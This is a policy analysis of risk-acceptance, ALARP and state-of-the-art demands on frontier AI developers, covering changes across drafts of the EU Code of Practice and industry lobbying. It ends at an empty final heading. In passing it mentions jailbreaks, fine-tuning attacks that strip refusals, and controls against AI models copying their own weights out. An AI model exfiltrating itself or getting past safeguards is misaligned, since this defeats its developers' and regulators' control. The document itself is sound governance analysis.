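# How frontier AI developers have responded to demands for acceptable risk and state-of-the-art safeguards

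## Three different demands: acceptable risk, continual reduction and the state of the art

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Governments and researchers have pressed them to limit the risk that these models could help people mount cyberattacks or acquire biological weapons, or could escape human control. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which they would treat severe, unmitigated risks as intolerable. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Those providers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025), or "the Code", to show that they comply.

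In *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter said they assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies that had a safety framework by November 2025, meaning a published policy on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and release decisions. Companies can also respond to the demands on them by commenting in a consultation, signing the Code or refusing to, writing a report for a regulator, or holding a model back when their own limit applies.

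Regulators and researchers make three demands of frontier AI developers that people often treat as one: keep risk below a stated level, keep reducing it, and use the best safeguards there are. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) classes all three as "risk acceptance criteria", meaning conditions under which an organisation may accept a risk. The term is reasonable, but the three demands differ in what ends the developer's duty, and a company can meet one while failing another.

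### Acceptable risk

Under an acceptance rule, the developer estimates residual risk, the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place, and may go ahead if that risk meets a criterion set beforehand. Safety-critical industries usually state the criterion as a severity of harm paired with a likelihood, for a specific use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites Koessler and colleagues' example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

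Once the estimated risk is below the limit, a pure acceptance rule requires no further reduction, however easy it would be. The rule's attraction is that the company commits to a limit before it knows the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that whatever risk they found is acceptable. They also concede that fixing the limit early tempts companies to understate the estimate instead.

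### Continual reduction and ALARP

A duty of continual reduction still applies after the risk has reached a tolerable level. Its best-developed legal form is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The idea goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the Court of Appeal considered in that case whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 then required British employers to meet their general duties "so far as is reasonably practicable", and HSE still takes the meaning of the phrase from *Edwards*.

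The court's test weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An employer may leave a measure out only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* contrasts this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, where a measure goes ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. ALARP presumes that the employer will adopt the measure, so the employer may have to do so even when the costs exceed the benefits.

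How far costs can exceed benefits is a matter of judgement. HSE has no formula, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance. HSE's nuclear directorate uses rules of thumb that date from a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Under these, employers should accept costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. Employers must accept a greater disproportion when the risk is larger.

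In many industries, ALARP applies between two fixed risk thresholds. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and risk below the lower one requires no further measures. In the British nuclear industry, the thresholds are a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-1,000,000 chance per plant-year that a member of the public dies. A regulator can therefore impose both an acceptance limit and a duty to reduce risk.

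HSE lists as a fallacy the belief that ALARP means raising standards continually. Employers should review new controls from time to time as they become available, but they do not have to adopt the best control on the market if its cost is grossly disproportionate to what it would achieve.

Without the cost ceiling, it is hard to say where the duty ends. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act set no such ceiling for "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education, and required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examines the effect of the same phrase in medical-device regulation, where the Commission had objected to taking economic considerations into account. The bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when risk had been reduced enough, and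 some consultants advised manufacturers who wanted to weigh costs to do so in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that the stricter wording encourages firms to fudge. The incentive they describe is clear, though their evidence is better on the advice firms received than on what firms then did.

### The state of the art

A state-of-the-art rule requires a developer to use the best method or safeguard currently available, so the standard rises as methods improve. Because the rule doesn't depend on an estimate of risk, it can oblige a developer to add a safeguard to a model that is already very safe. A developer can also comply fully with the rule and still have a model that is too dangerous to release, because the best safeguard available may be poor. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that sophisticated attackers could get past AI safeguards about half the time with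 ten attempts.

The meaning of "state of the art" is unclear. In a 2022 draft request for AI standards, the Commission defined it as a "developed stage of technical capability" based on consolidated findings, and said it need not include research still at the experimental stage. Fraser and Bello y Villarino find this definition close to circular because it does not settle whether technical standards must match the state of the art or determine it. They add that for medical devices, the term seems to mean something like current good practice in the industry, which is much less than the most that technology allows.

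British practice distinguishes between these ideas. If a few employers adopt an unusually high standard, HSE does not treat it as ALARP until it has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. A state-of-the-art rule might bind everyone to that standard at once. The difference matters a lot among 5 to 15 companies, because one developer can change what counts as the best current practice by adopting or dropping a safeguard.

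### One filter under each rule

The rules can lead to different decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer's limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that its model causes a $100 billion harm, and it estimates the chance with its present safeguards at 1 in 20,000. The expected loss is then $5 million a year. Another filter on the model's answers would halve the chance to 1 in 40,000 and cost $5 million a year to run, twice the $2.5 million it would save in expected loss.

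The acceptance rule does not require the filter, because 1 in 20,000 is already inside the limit. The filter also fails a plain cost-benefit test. ALARP with a disproportion factor of ten requires it, and would do so at any price up to $25 million a year. These calculations don't matter under the state-of-the-art rule, which requires the filter only if the best current practice includes one.

The ALARP result depends on the factor. At the British figure of two for low public risks, the filter is borderline. There is a decent argument for using ten here, since HSE expects the severity of major accidents to count as well as the risk to any one person, and a $100 billion accident is very severe. The result also assumes that 1 in 20,000 falls in the ALARP band. A developer that treated 1 in 10,000 as the level below which it need do nothing more would not need the filter under ALARP either.

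Suppose next that the developer could go on adding filters, each halving the remaining chance for another $5 million a year.

| Filter | Yearly chance of the harm afterwards | Expected loss removed per year | Cost divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 40,000 | $2.5 million | 2 |
| Second | 1 in 80,000 | $1.25 million | 4 |
| Third | 1 in 160,000 | $625,000 | 8 |
| Fourth | 1 in 320,000 | $312,500 | 16 |

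With a factor of ten, ALARP requires the first three filters but not the fourth. It might not require the third either, since the factor should shrink as the risk does. An open-ended duty to reduce risk as far as possible would require all four filters and then a fifth.

These conclusions depend on the estimate of 1 in 20,000. If the true figure is 1 in 5,000, the model is over the limit, and the first filter provides $10 million in benefits for $5 million, so it passes even the plain cost-benefit test. An estimate for an event that has never happened could easily be off by a factor of four. HSE asks employers to check whether their conclusions hold when they vary their assumptions, and these would not. It also does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as the sole argument for an ALARP decision.

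### Capability thresholds in place of probabilities

Ziosi and colleagues report that the industry usually expresses its acceptance criteria as capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a level of model ability, such as being able to give real help with a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards. Frontier developers mostly do not use a yearly probability of harm.

Koessler and colleagues explain why risk is harder to estimate than capability. There is little data on past AI incidents, so risk estimates have to rely on modelling and expert judgement. Rare, extreme events are hard to estimate in any industry, and researchers have a poor grasp of how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Developers can measure a capability much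 more easily, by setting the model tasks and scoring the results. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on those thresholds. In 2024 they found no company with clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept.

Judging a model by its capabilities instead of its risk can err on the side of caution. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. They did not need to show that an attack was likely. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds which ignore likelihood can be too strict, since would-be attackers may lack access to the model or society may have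 improved its defences.

Ziosi and colleagues are more worried that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the circumstances that make it more or less likely. Safeguards then become harder to justify and calibrate, because they are no longer tied to a concrete accident scenario. Companies also apply the thresholds differently. Some treat reaching one as a signal to stop, others as a signal to add the next set of protections. Many leave out a safety margin, an allowance for error in the tests and the safeguards, although the Code calls for one. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the tolerable frequency of catastrophic accidents for everyone.

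Without the probabilities, the filter example changes under every rule. Under the acceptance rule, a developer that finds its model has crossed a capability threshold consults its policy for the safeguards such a model needs. If the policy lists the filter, the developer installs it, even if the real chance of disaster is 1 in 10 million. If the policy doesn't list the filter, the developer can release the model without knowing whether the chance is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 200. The duty still ends at a fixed point, but that point is now a set of safeguards the company has judged adequate instead of a numerical limit on risk.

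The lack of a risk estimate affects the state-of-the-art rule least, because the rule does not require one. A developer can compare two filters by how many attacks each one stops, but it cannot tell whether the better filter is good enough without some idea of the risk.

ALARP is harder to apply without probabilities, because it weighs the cost of a safeguard against the risk it would remove. But HSE accepts qualitative comparisons. For a new technology without established good practice, it expects employers to follow what good practice there is and then consider whether they can do more, with a presumption in favour of doing it. A developer could reason this way about a filter without estimating probabilities, but an outsider would find it hard to check a claim that the cost of doing more was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

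*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which calls for AI companies to borrow more from established safety engineering, observes that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity term in a standard risk assessment would seem to be infinite. It suggests that ALARP eases this difficulty because the risk owner can deploy the system once further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. That argument seems incomplete, because if the harm is infinite, so is the value of any reduction in its probability, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. ALARP would then require reducing the risk as far as possible, unless someone puts a finite value on the catastrophe or decides that the remaining chance is too remote to count. The paper leaves these decisions to the risk owner. In Britain, the risk owner must be able to satisfy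 an inspector who has recognised good practice to measure against, but the paper acknowledges that frontier AI does not yet have settled standards of that kind.

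## How the EU's demand changed between the third draft and the final Code

Independent experts drafted the Code, the EU's attempt to write such standards down, over about nine months. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) included all three demands. Companies were to bring systemic risk down to acceptable levels, "further reduce" it as appropriate, and use state-of-the-art safeguards. The final text states the demand for acceptable risk more firmly but drops the duty to reduce risk further. It applies "state of the art" mainly to how a company measures risk, and requires only "appropriate" safeguards.

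The Code is voluntary, and signing it is not conclusive proof that a company meets Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act may therefore still require something that was dropped from the Code.

### The drafting timeline

The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, chose the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting. A public consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. Model providers also had a separate workshop on 23 October, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November. The second draft came out on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. Around 1,000 stakeholders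 took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The first draft drew 354 survey responses and the second 336. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final version, which appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it covers began to apply.

The table follows four demands through the last three texts.

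| Demand | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Safeguards reduce risk to acceptable levels | The same | Safeguards make risk acceptable, and the company proceeds only if it is |
| Reduction beyond that | Company may have to stop if it has not appropriately mitigated risk below the unacceptable level | "further reduce systemic risk as appropriate" | None |
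| Safety safeguards | State-of-the-art | Proportionate and state-of-the-art | "Appropriate" |
| Security | In line with level SL3 | State-of-the-art, at least SL3 or equivalent | "Adequate", against a goal the company defines |

### The duty to reduce risk further

The first draft covered both safety and security safeguards in a single measure. Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft on General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the safeguards as proportionate and tied to severity tiers, which is an acceptance rule with several steps.

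The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* split that measure in two, and it contained the strongest version of continual reduction. Under Commitment 11, companies were to reduce risks to acceptable levels. Under Commitment 13, they had to write down in advance when they would not develop or release a model. They were not to go ahead if their safeguards could not keep risk below an unacceptable level, or if they had not appropriately mitigated risk that was already below it. A company could therefore have to hold back a model that passed the acceptance test.

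In the third draft, the demand appeared in Commitment II.6, the clause on safety safeguards. The words "as appropriate" came with no disproportion factor of the kind British nuclear inspectors use, so a company could have argued that almost any extra filter was inappropriate. But it would have had to make that argument even for a model whose risk it had already found acceptable.

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits signatories under Commitment 5 to implementing appropriate safety mitigations "to ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". "Appropriate" now describes the mitigations, whereas in the March draft it described the further reduction of risk.

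The final Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Under the drafting principles of the second and third drafts, a proportionate measure had to be suitable and necessary and also avoid an excessive burden. The glossary has no burden test, which on its face is stricter on companies, although a recital still says that mitigation should be proportionate to the risk. But the word "necessary" favours companies, because if the purpose of a safeguard is to make risk acceptable, a safeguard that lowers an already acceptable risk is not necessary.

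The final Code probably does not require continual risk reduction, as the March draft did, though a regulator who wanted that demand back could cite several clauses. Recital (a) says that providers should "continuously assess and mitigate" systemic risks. Measure 1.2 obliges them to keep implementing mitigations throughout the model's life, in light of their tests, monitoring and incident reports. Another recital says that every clause should be interpreted in light of the objective of mitigating systemic risk, and that objective has no stated stopping point. But the continuous duty fits well enough with the stated purpose of Commitment 5, which is to keep systemic risks acceptable. Risk can rise after release, because attackers find ways around a safeguard or the developer gives the model new tools, and the company then has to bring it back down.

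A smaller deletion may matter more in a dispute. The third draft's preamble had signatories recognise that the Code's lack of a particular commitment did not relieve them of responsibility for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The final recitals omit this. The AI Act still applies in full, but a company that signs the Code no longer acknowledges that its duties go beyond those listed.

### How the acceptance test works

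Measures 4.1 and 4.2 contain the core of the final Code's demand. Measure 4.1 sets out how a company should decide whether risk is acceptable, and Measure 4.2 sets out what it should do once it has decided.

A signatory first defines "systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, though the signatory may also include risk estimates or the model's behavioural tendencies. At least one tier must lie beyond what the current model can do. A signatory may use another kind of criterion where tiers do not suit the risk, except for four risks that the Code names: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

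The company must then describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify why using them that way ensures acceptable risk. The definitions are circular, because the glossary has no entry for "acceptable" and defines acceptance criteria as whatever criteria the signatory's own framework uses to decide whether risk is acceptable. The company has to give its reasons to the AI Office, but the Code sets no level of acceptable risk that either of them can use to judge those reasons.

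The drafters had earlier tried to narrow that freedom. Under the second draft, every identified risk needed a tier at which the company would consider the risk unacceptable, at least without safeguards. Where possible, companies would define tiers on a fixed scale that allowed comparison between them, and they would follow any AI Office guidance on where the unacceptable level lay. Measure 4.1 omits these requirements. It now requires tiers to be based on capabilities, but it is less strict about the content of the criteria. The AI Office could still issue guidance, and a recital requires readers to interpret the chapter in accordance with that guidance. Without it, two signatories can both comply while setting different limits for the same danger.

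Next, the company compares its assessment with the criteria and leaves a safety margin. The second draft called for a "considerable" margin and the final text for an "appropriate" one, but the final text gives more detail on what the margin must allow for: capabilities that improve after testing, tests that did not bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that attackers circumvent or disable.

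In the filter example, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the developer's estimate is 1 in 20,000. If the developer accepts that its estimate could be too low by a factor of four, it must treat the risk as 1 in 5,000, which is over the limit. One filter brings the cautious figure to exactly 1 in 10,000, and a second brings it safely below. A margin can therefore require safeguards that the estimate alone would not, which partly makes up for the lost duty. But it requires nothing more after the second filter, whereas ALARP with a disproportion factor of ten would require at least a third. The developer also chooses the margin. With a factor of two, the risk would count as exactly 1 in 10,000 from the start, and the developer could reasonably claim to need no filter.

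Few companies will do this arithmetic, and Measure 3.4 does not require it. The measure requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be a label such as "moderate" or an entry in a risk matrix, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact.

Measure 4.2 is the part that became stricter. The third draft's Commitment II.5 asked companies to use their comparison "to inform" the decision on whether to proceed. Under the final Code, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, the company must take several steps before proceeding. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. It must repeat this process until the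 risks are acceptable.

In the full assessment under Measure 1.2, adding safeguards is the fourth step, which a company reaches only if it has judged the risks unacceptable at the third. If it judges them acceptable the first time, it can put the model on the market without any new safeguard. It must later review the model and update its report to the AI Office when something undermines its justification for accepting the risks, and normally every six months for its most capable models. In these reviews, the company must judge whether the risk is still acceptable, but not whether it could cheaply reduce it further.

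The procedure's strictness therefore depends on the criteria. With strict criteria and an honestly set margin, the rule that a company may not proceed is a hard limit, firmer than anything in Commitment II.5, but a company with lax criteria can satisfy every step without changing what it does.

### Where "state of the art" survived

The final Code still uses the phrase "state-of-the-art". Commitment 1 commits each signatory to adopting a state-of-the-art safety framework, and Measure 1.3 requires updates that keep it at least state-of-the-art. Measures 3.2 to 3.4 apply "at least state-of-the-art" to model evaluations, risk modelling (working out the routes by which a model could cause harm) and risk estimation. An appendix extends the standard to techniques for eliciting a model's full abilities during tests and for checking whether safeguards work.

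Almost everything on that list concerns finding out how dangerous a model is. The second and third drafts had also applied the standard to safety safeguards. Measure 5.1 of the final Code instead requires safeguards to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". That covers jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to remove those refusals. This robustness is compulsory because the glossary treats anything after "including" as a minimum. Whether it is sufficient again depends on whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

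Measure 5.1 then gives eight safeguards only as examples, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse requests and limiting access to vetted users. The second draft, from December, encouraged companies to consider a similar list of six, so no version from then on required a particular safety safeguard.

There is a good argument for this arrangement. A company that uses a mediocre filter must still test it with the best available techniques, and the more its verdict of acceptable risk depends on the filter, the more thorough the tests must be. An accurate test of a poor filter ought to show high remaining risk, and Measure 4.2 would then force the company to improve it. If the tests are good enough, a separate rule about the quality of the filter adds little. The Code's drafters gave a related reason in the second draft for not prescribing a fixed set of safeguards,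 which they said could become outdated or even counterproductive.

The argument works only where the acceptance criteria are strict. It also does not cover the case where the third draft's demands differed from an acceptance rule, which is when a model is already within the limit and a better safeguard becomes available.

The definition of "state of the art" became more demanding, even as the drafters applied the term to fewer things. In the second draft, state-of-the-art safeguards were the best-known procedures, applied in proportion to the risk, and companies could take account of any benefits lost because of a safeguard. The final glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what providers of these models accept as best at a given time. If the drafters had kept "state-of-the-art" for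 safeguards under this definition, signatories would have had to go beyond what their own industry accepts as best.

Several other clauses could restore the state-of-the-art standard for safeguards, and recital (a) is the most promising. In it, signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" them to adopt at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. This very narrow exception would not cover the three developers that strengthened safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. Read strictly, the recital would require such companies to adopt state-of-the-art safeguards regardless of their acceptance criteria.

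That reading has two weaknesses. The word "often" allows for cases where risk remains but the state of the art is not required. And a recital is not itself a commitment, though it records what signatories recognise and guides how the commitments are read. The glossary helps the regulator less than the recital does, because it lets a company reach an appropriate measure through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice is the lowest of these standards, though a company that lags behind its peers would still have trouble calling its safeguards appropriate. The handful of providers define best practice collectively, whereas in Britain HSE makes that decision.

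The AI Office could also use Commitment 1, which requires a framework to describe, at a high level, the safeguards the company would need at each tier. It could argue that a framework listing outdated safeguards is not state-of-the-art. This argument seems sound, though a high-level description gives the Office little detail to assess. If a company relies on a best practice or state-of-the-art measure to comply with the Code, it would also have to show, on request, why it chose that measure.

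Recital (f) encourages providers to advance the state of the art, including by reaching equal safety more efficiently, but does not require them to. The European Commission (2025) nevertheless describes the whole chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices", which is accurate for evaluations but overstated for safeguards.

### Security and the RAND levels

The Code treats security separately from safety. Its security requirements mostly concern the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's filters. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should withstand. SL3 should withstand capable criminal groups and insiders, while SL4 and SL5 should withstand states.

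The first draft did not set a security level. It invited comments on which cybersecurity standards should apply at which tier of severity, as the law firm Akin noted in *EU AI Act in Action* (2024). The second draft chose SL3 in response to requests for more concrete safeguards, and encouraged companies that expected state attackers to aim for SL4 or above. The drafters said they anticipated feedback on the level. Commitment II.7 of the third draft was more demanding. It required companies to have state-of-the-art security that met at least SL3 or its equivalent, and to achieve higher goals such as SL4 or SL5 as the detailed measures specified.

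Under Commitment 6 of the final Code, companies commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and under Measure 6.1 each company defines a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. Neither clause mentions RAND's security levels. Read alone, the two clauses appear to let companies choose their own level of security.

The final Code keeps the SL3 attacker as the minimum a developer's security goal must cover, though it doesn't use the SL3 label. The goal must cover "non-state external threats" and insider threats. The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with substantial attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target. RAND's description of the outside attacker at SL3 is nearly the same, with the budget in dollars. Insider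 threats include AI models that try to copy themselves out.

Appendix 4 includes much of what the label would have required. Companies must keep a registry of every copy of the weights, encrypt stored copies, vet staff who could access the weights, and limit how many people have direct access. Samwald and colleagues carried most of these requirements over from the second draft. They added isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself out, checks on training data for tampering, and periodic integrity tests for staff. A company may replace any listed control with another that achieves the same objective if it explains the choice to the AI Office.

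Some controls got weaker. The second draft required frequent reviews by an accredited third party, while Appendix 4 of the final Code requires independent reviews "as appropriate", and only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. The company may also phase in its controls as a model's capabilities grow. Commitment 6 exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, on the reasonable ground that a thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

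The larger loss is above SL3, where Commitment II.7 of the third draft had named the levels that would follow. In the final Code, state attackers fall under "other expected threat actors", and the company decides whom it expects. It must consider its models' current and expected capabilities, which ought to lead developers of the strongest models to plan for foreign intelligence services. RAND's report now appears only in Measure 7.3, as an example of guidance a company can compare its security against when it reports to the AI Office.

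### Who caused the changes

The deletions were made between 11 March and 10 July 2025, but the texts do not show who asked for them, or whether anyone did. The second draft had boxes explaining its changes, which mention feedback from "some respondents" without naming them. The final Code has no such boxes.

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs credited feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They also mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without saying which clauses these affected. Legal constraints are a plausible reason for dropping the demand for further reduction, because a code that helps companies comply with Article 55 is open to challenge if it demands more than the Article does. The chairs may also have wanted a shorter text, since they said in March that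 they were simplifying the Code.

Pressure from companies is just as plausible an explanation. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, criticized provisions as inflexible or going beyond the AI Act. The chairs could have accepted that complaint about Commitments II.6 and II.7, or reached the same view from the text of the Act. Pressure alone would not easily explain why, in the same months, they replaced "inform the decision" with a rule that companies may proceed only if risk is acceptable.

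## What developers asked for in consultations

Microsoft filed the submission in the German lobby register that called the third draft inflexible. The register's entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2024), names the company's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, as the filer and lists nine papers, at least two of them about drafts of the Code. Microsoft sent the two-page *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February 2025 and the five-page *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* on 8 April.

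Both dates fall after the official comment rounds closed. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs asked for feedback by 15 January, and feedback on the third draft was due by 30 March. Microsoft may have sent the AI Office the same arguments, but the register covers only what was sent to Berlin. The two papers therefore show what Microsoft wanted a national government to know or press for, which is probably close to what it told the drafters.

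### The public submissions

The AI Office collected comments on the Code through a survey for participants, and few developers seem to have published their answers. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024), the register entry for Google's German subsidiary, lists six papers that Google sent to ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. One, 102 pages long, went to the economics ministry on 15 January, the day comments on the second draft were due. Google said it wanted a Code with obligations that companies could implement and that matched the Act's requirements. Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google later confirmed it had commented on the Code and said the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals "than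 where it began".

Searches found no published comment on the Code by OpenAI or by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Anthropic, Meta and Mistral may have commented. Microsoft's papers are a poor guide to what those three companies wanted, since Meta later refused to sign the Code.

The Forum did comment on AI 800-1, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted in 2024 on preventing people from misusing powerful models. The Forum based its response (Frontier Model Forum, 2024) on "areas of consensus", which makes the response the closest thing to a joint position of the largest developers. NIST then issued a revised draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and invited more comments.

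The G7 countries also have a reporting framework, which the OECD runs as a public questionnaire. One answer in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is apparently Google's, because it refers to "Our Frontier Safety Framework", the name of Google DeepMind's policy. The company said it tests its models and safeguards against benchmarks for safety, privacy and security, and that its approach "evolves" as technology, risks and measurement techniques change. The question was about how the company identifies and evaluates risks, so the answer gives little information about how much risk it would accept.

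### What Microsoft asked for

In its February paper, Microsoft asked the drafters to make the Code "outcome-oriented", stating what companies must achieve and leaving the method to them. This request was clearest for the rules on protecting stored model weights, which Microsoft said should vary with the risk of losing each asset and defer to existing technical standards where possible. Microsoft also asked the drafters to remove a commitment to spend a set percentage of engineering hours on risk assessment, and to stop requiring reports every six months. It objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models.

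In its April paper, Microsoft asked that outside assessment of models be optional and that companies report only confirmed serious incidents, not "near-misses" (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). It proposed moving harmful manipulation from the list of risks that every signatory must assess to one that signatories need only consider. It also objected to requiring formal qualifications, such as a PhD, for a company's own evaluators.

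Microsoft also asked for a shorter text, and suggested merging Commitments II.2, II.4, II.6 and II.7 because they overlapped. It did not object to the duty in Commitment II.6 to "further reduce" risk that was already acceptable, or to the demand for state-of-the-art safeguards in the same commitment. A merger could have removed the duty or kept it, so the paper is weak evidence that Microsoft wanted it gone, and it does not show that the company welcomed it either. The five-page paper includes a minor complaint about PhDs, so the lack of an objection to the duty suggests that Microsoft saw little threat in a clause qualified by "as appropriate".

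In the February paper, Microsoft complained of "reversing the burden of proof" in Measures 2.3 and 2.4, which deal with copyright. It did not extend the complaint to safety, so the phrase is not an objection to ALARP's presumption in favour of further safeguards.

Microsoft got some of what it wanted in the final Code. Each company now defines its own security goal and may replace a listed control with an equivalent one. Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade body, welcomed the emphasis on results and the absence of prescribed methods in the safety rules. Other requests failed. Harmful manipulation is still one of the four named risks, safety and security safeguards are still in separate commitments, and companies must normally update their reports on the most capable models every six months.

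Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, found that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the drafting, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Microsoft's mixed results show that the chairs did not grant companies every request. But its successful requests directly affect how well a company must protect its models, while two of the failed ones concern reports and the arrangement of the text.

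### The objection that the Code exceeds the AI Act

Microsoft's most frequent complaint was that the drafts demanded more than the AI Act does. It argued that the third draft required external assessment, whereas Recital 114 of the Act lets providers use internal or external testing "as appropriate". It said the Act covers only confirmed incidents, not near-misses. It also objected that several measures had companies evaluate finished AI systems, which the Act regulates separately from the underlying models.

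That last complaint had support outside the industry. ACM Europe TPC (2024), the European policy committee of a professional society for computing, found that many measures in an early draft of the Code depended on how other companies deployed a model. It recommended that the Code cover only models, as its title indicates.

The general objection is weak. Article 55 of the Act tells providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks without saying how, so any useful code will contain requirements that the Act doesn't mention. The better test is whether a requirement is a reasonable way to meet that duty. Outside assessment is the hardest requirement for the drafters to defend, because the Act addresses it and leaves a choice between internal and outside testing. Even so, the Act's phrase "as appropriate" gives them room to specify when internal testing is not enough, for example when a company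 has a strong commercial interest in the result. Requirements on near-misses are easier to defend as part of assessing risk, because events that almost caused harm are evidence of how likely harm is. This supports keeping records of near-misses more than it supports sending each one to the regulator.

The most authoritative reply came from seven members of the European Parliament who had led work on the Act, although they were answering a different question. They wrote to the Commission about the third draft of the Code. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports their alarm that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, told the AI Office that the draft was moving away from "the spirit of the EU AI Act". These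 critics and Microsoft can both be right, because the critics thought the Code covered too few risks, while Microsoft thought it prescribed too much about how to assess the ones it covered.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, took the opposite position to Microsoft when lobbying on testing. In its register entry, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2024), it asked for a Code that makes testing by qualified, independent third parties compulsory. This request fits the Act's purpose better than its text, so Recital 114 remains Microsoft's best argument.

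Companies also make this objection to rules unrelated to catastrophic risk. Commenting in 2026 on a draft code for labelling AI-generated content, Google said it contained provisions that had no clear legal basis in the Act, were disproportionate and were too prescriptive. The objection may be justified in both cases, but the fact that a company raises it is weak evidence that a particular safety duty is unreasonable.

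### Immature science

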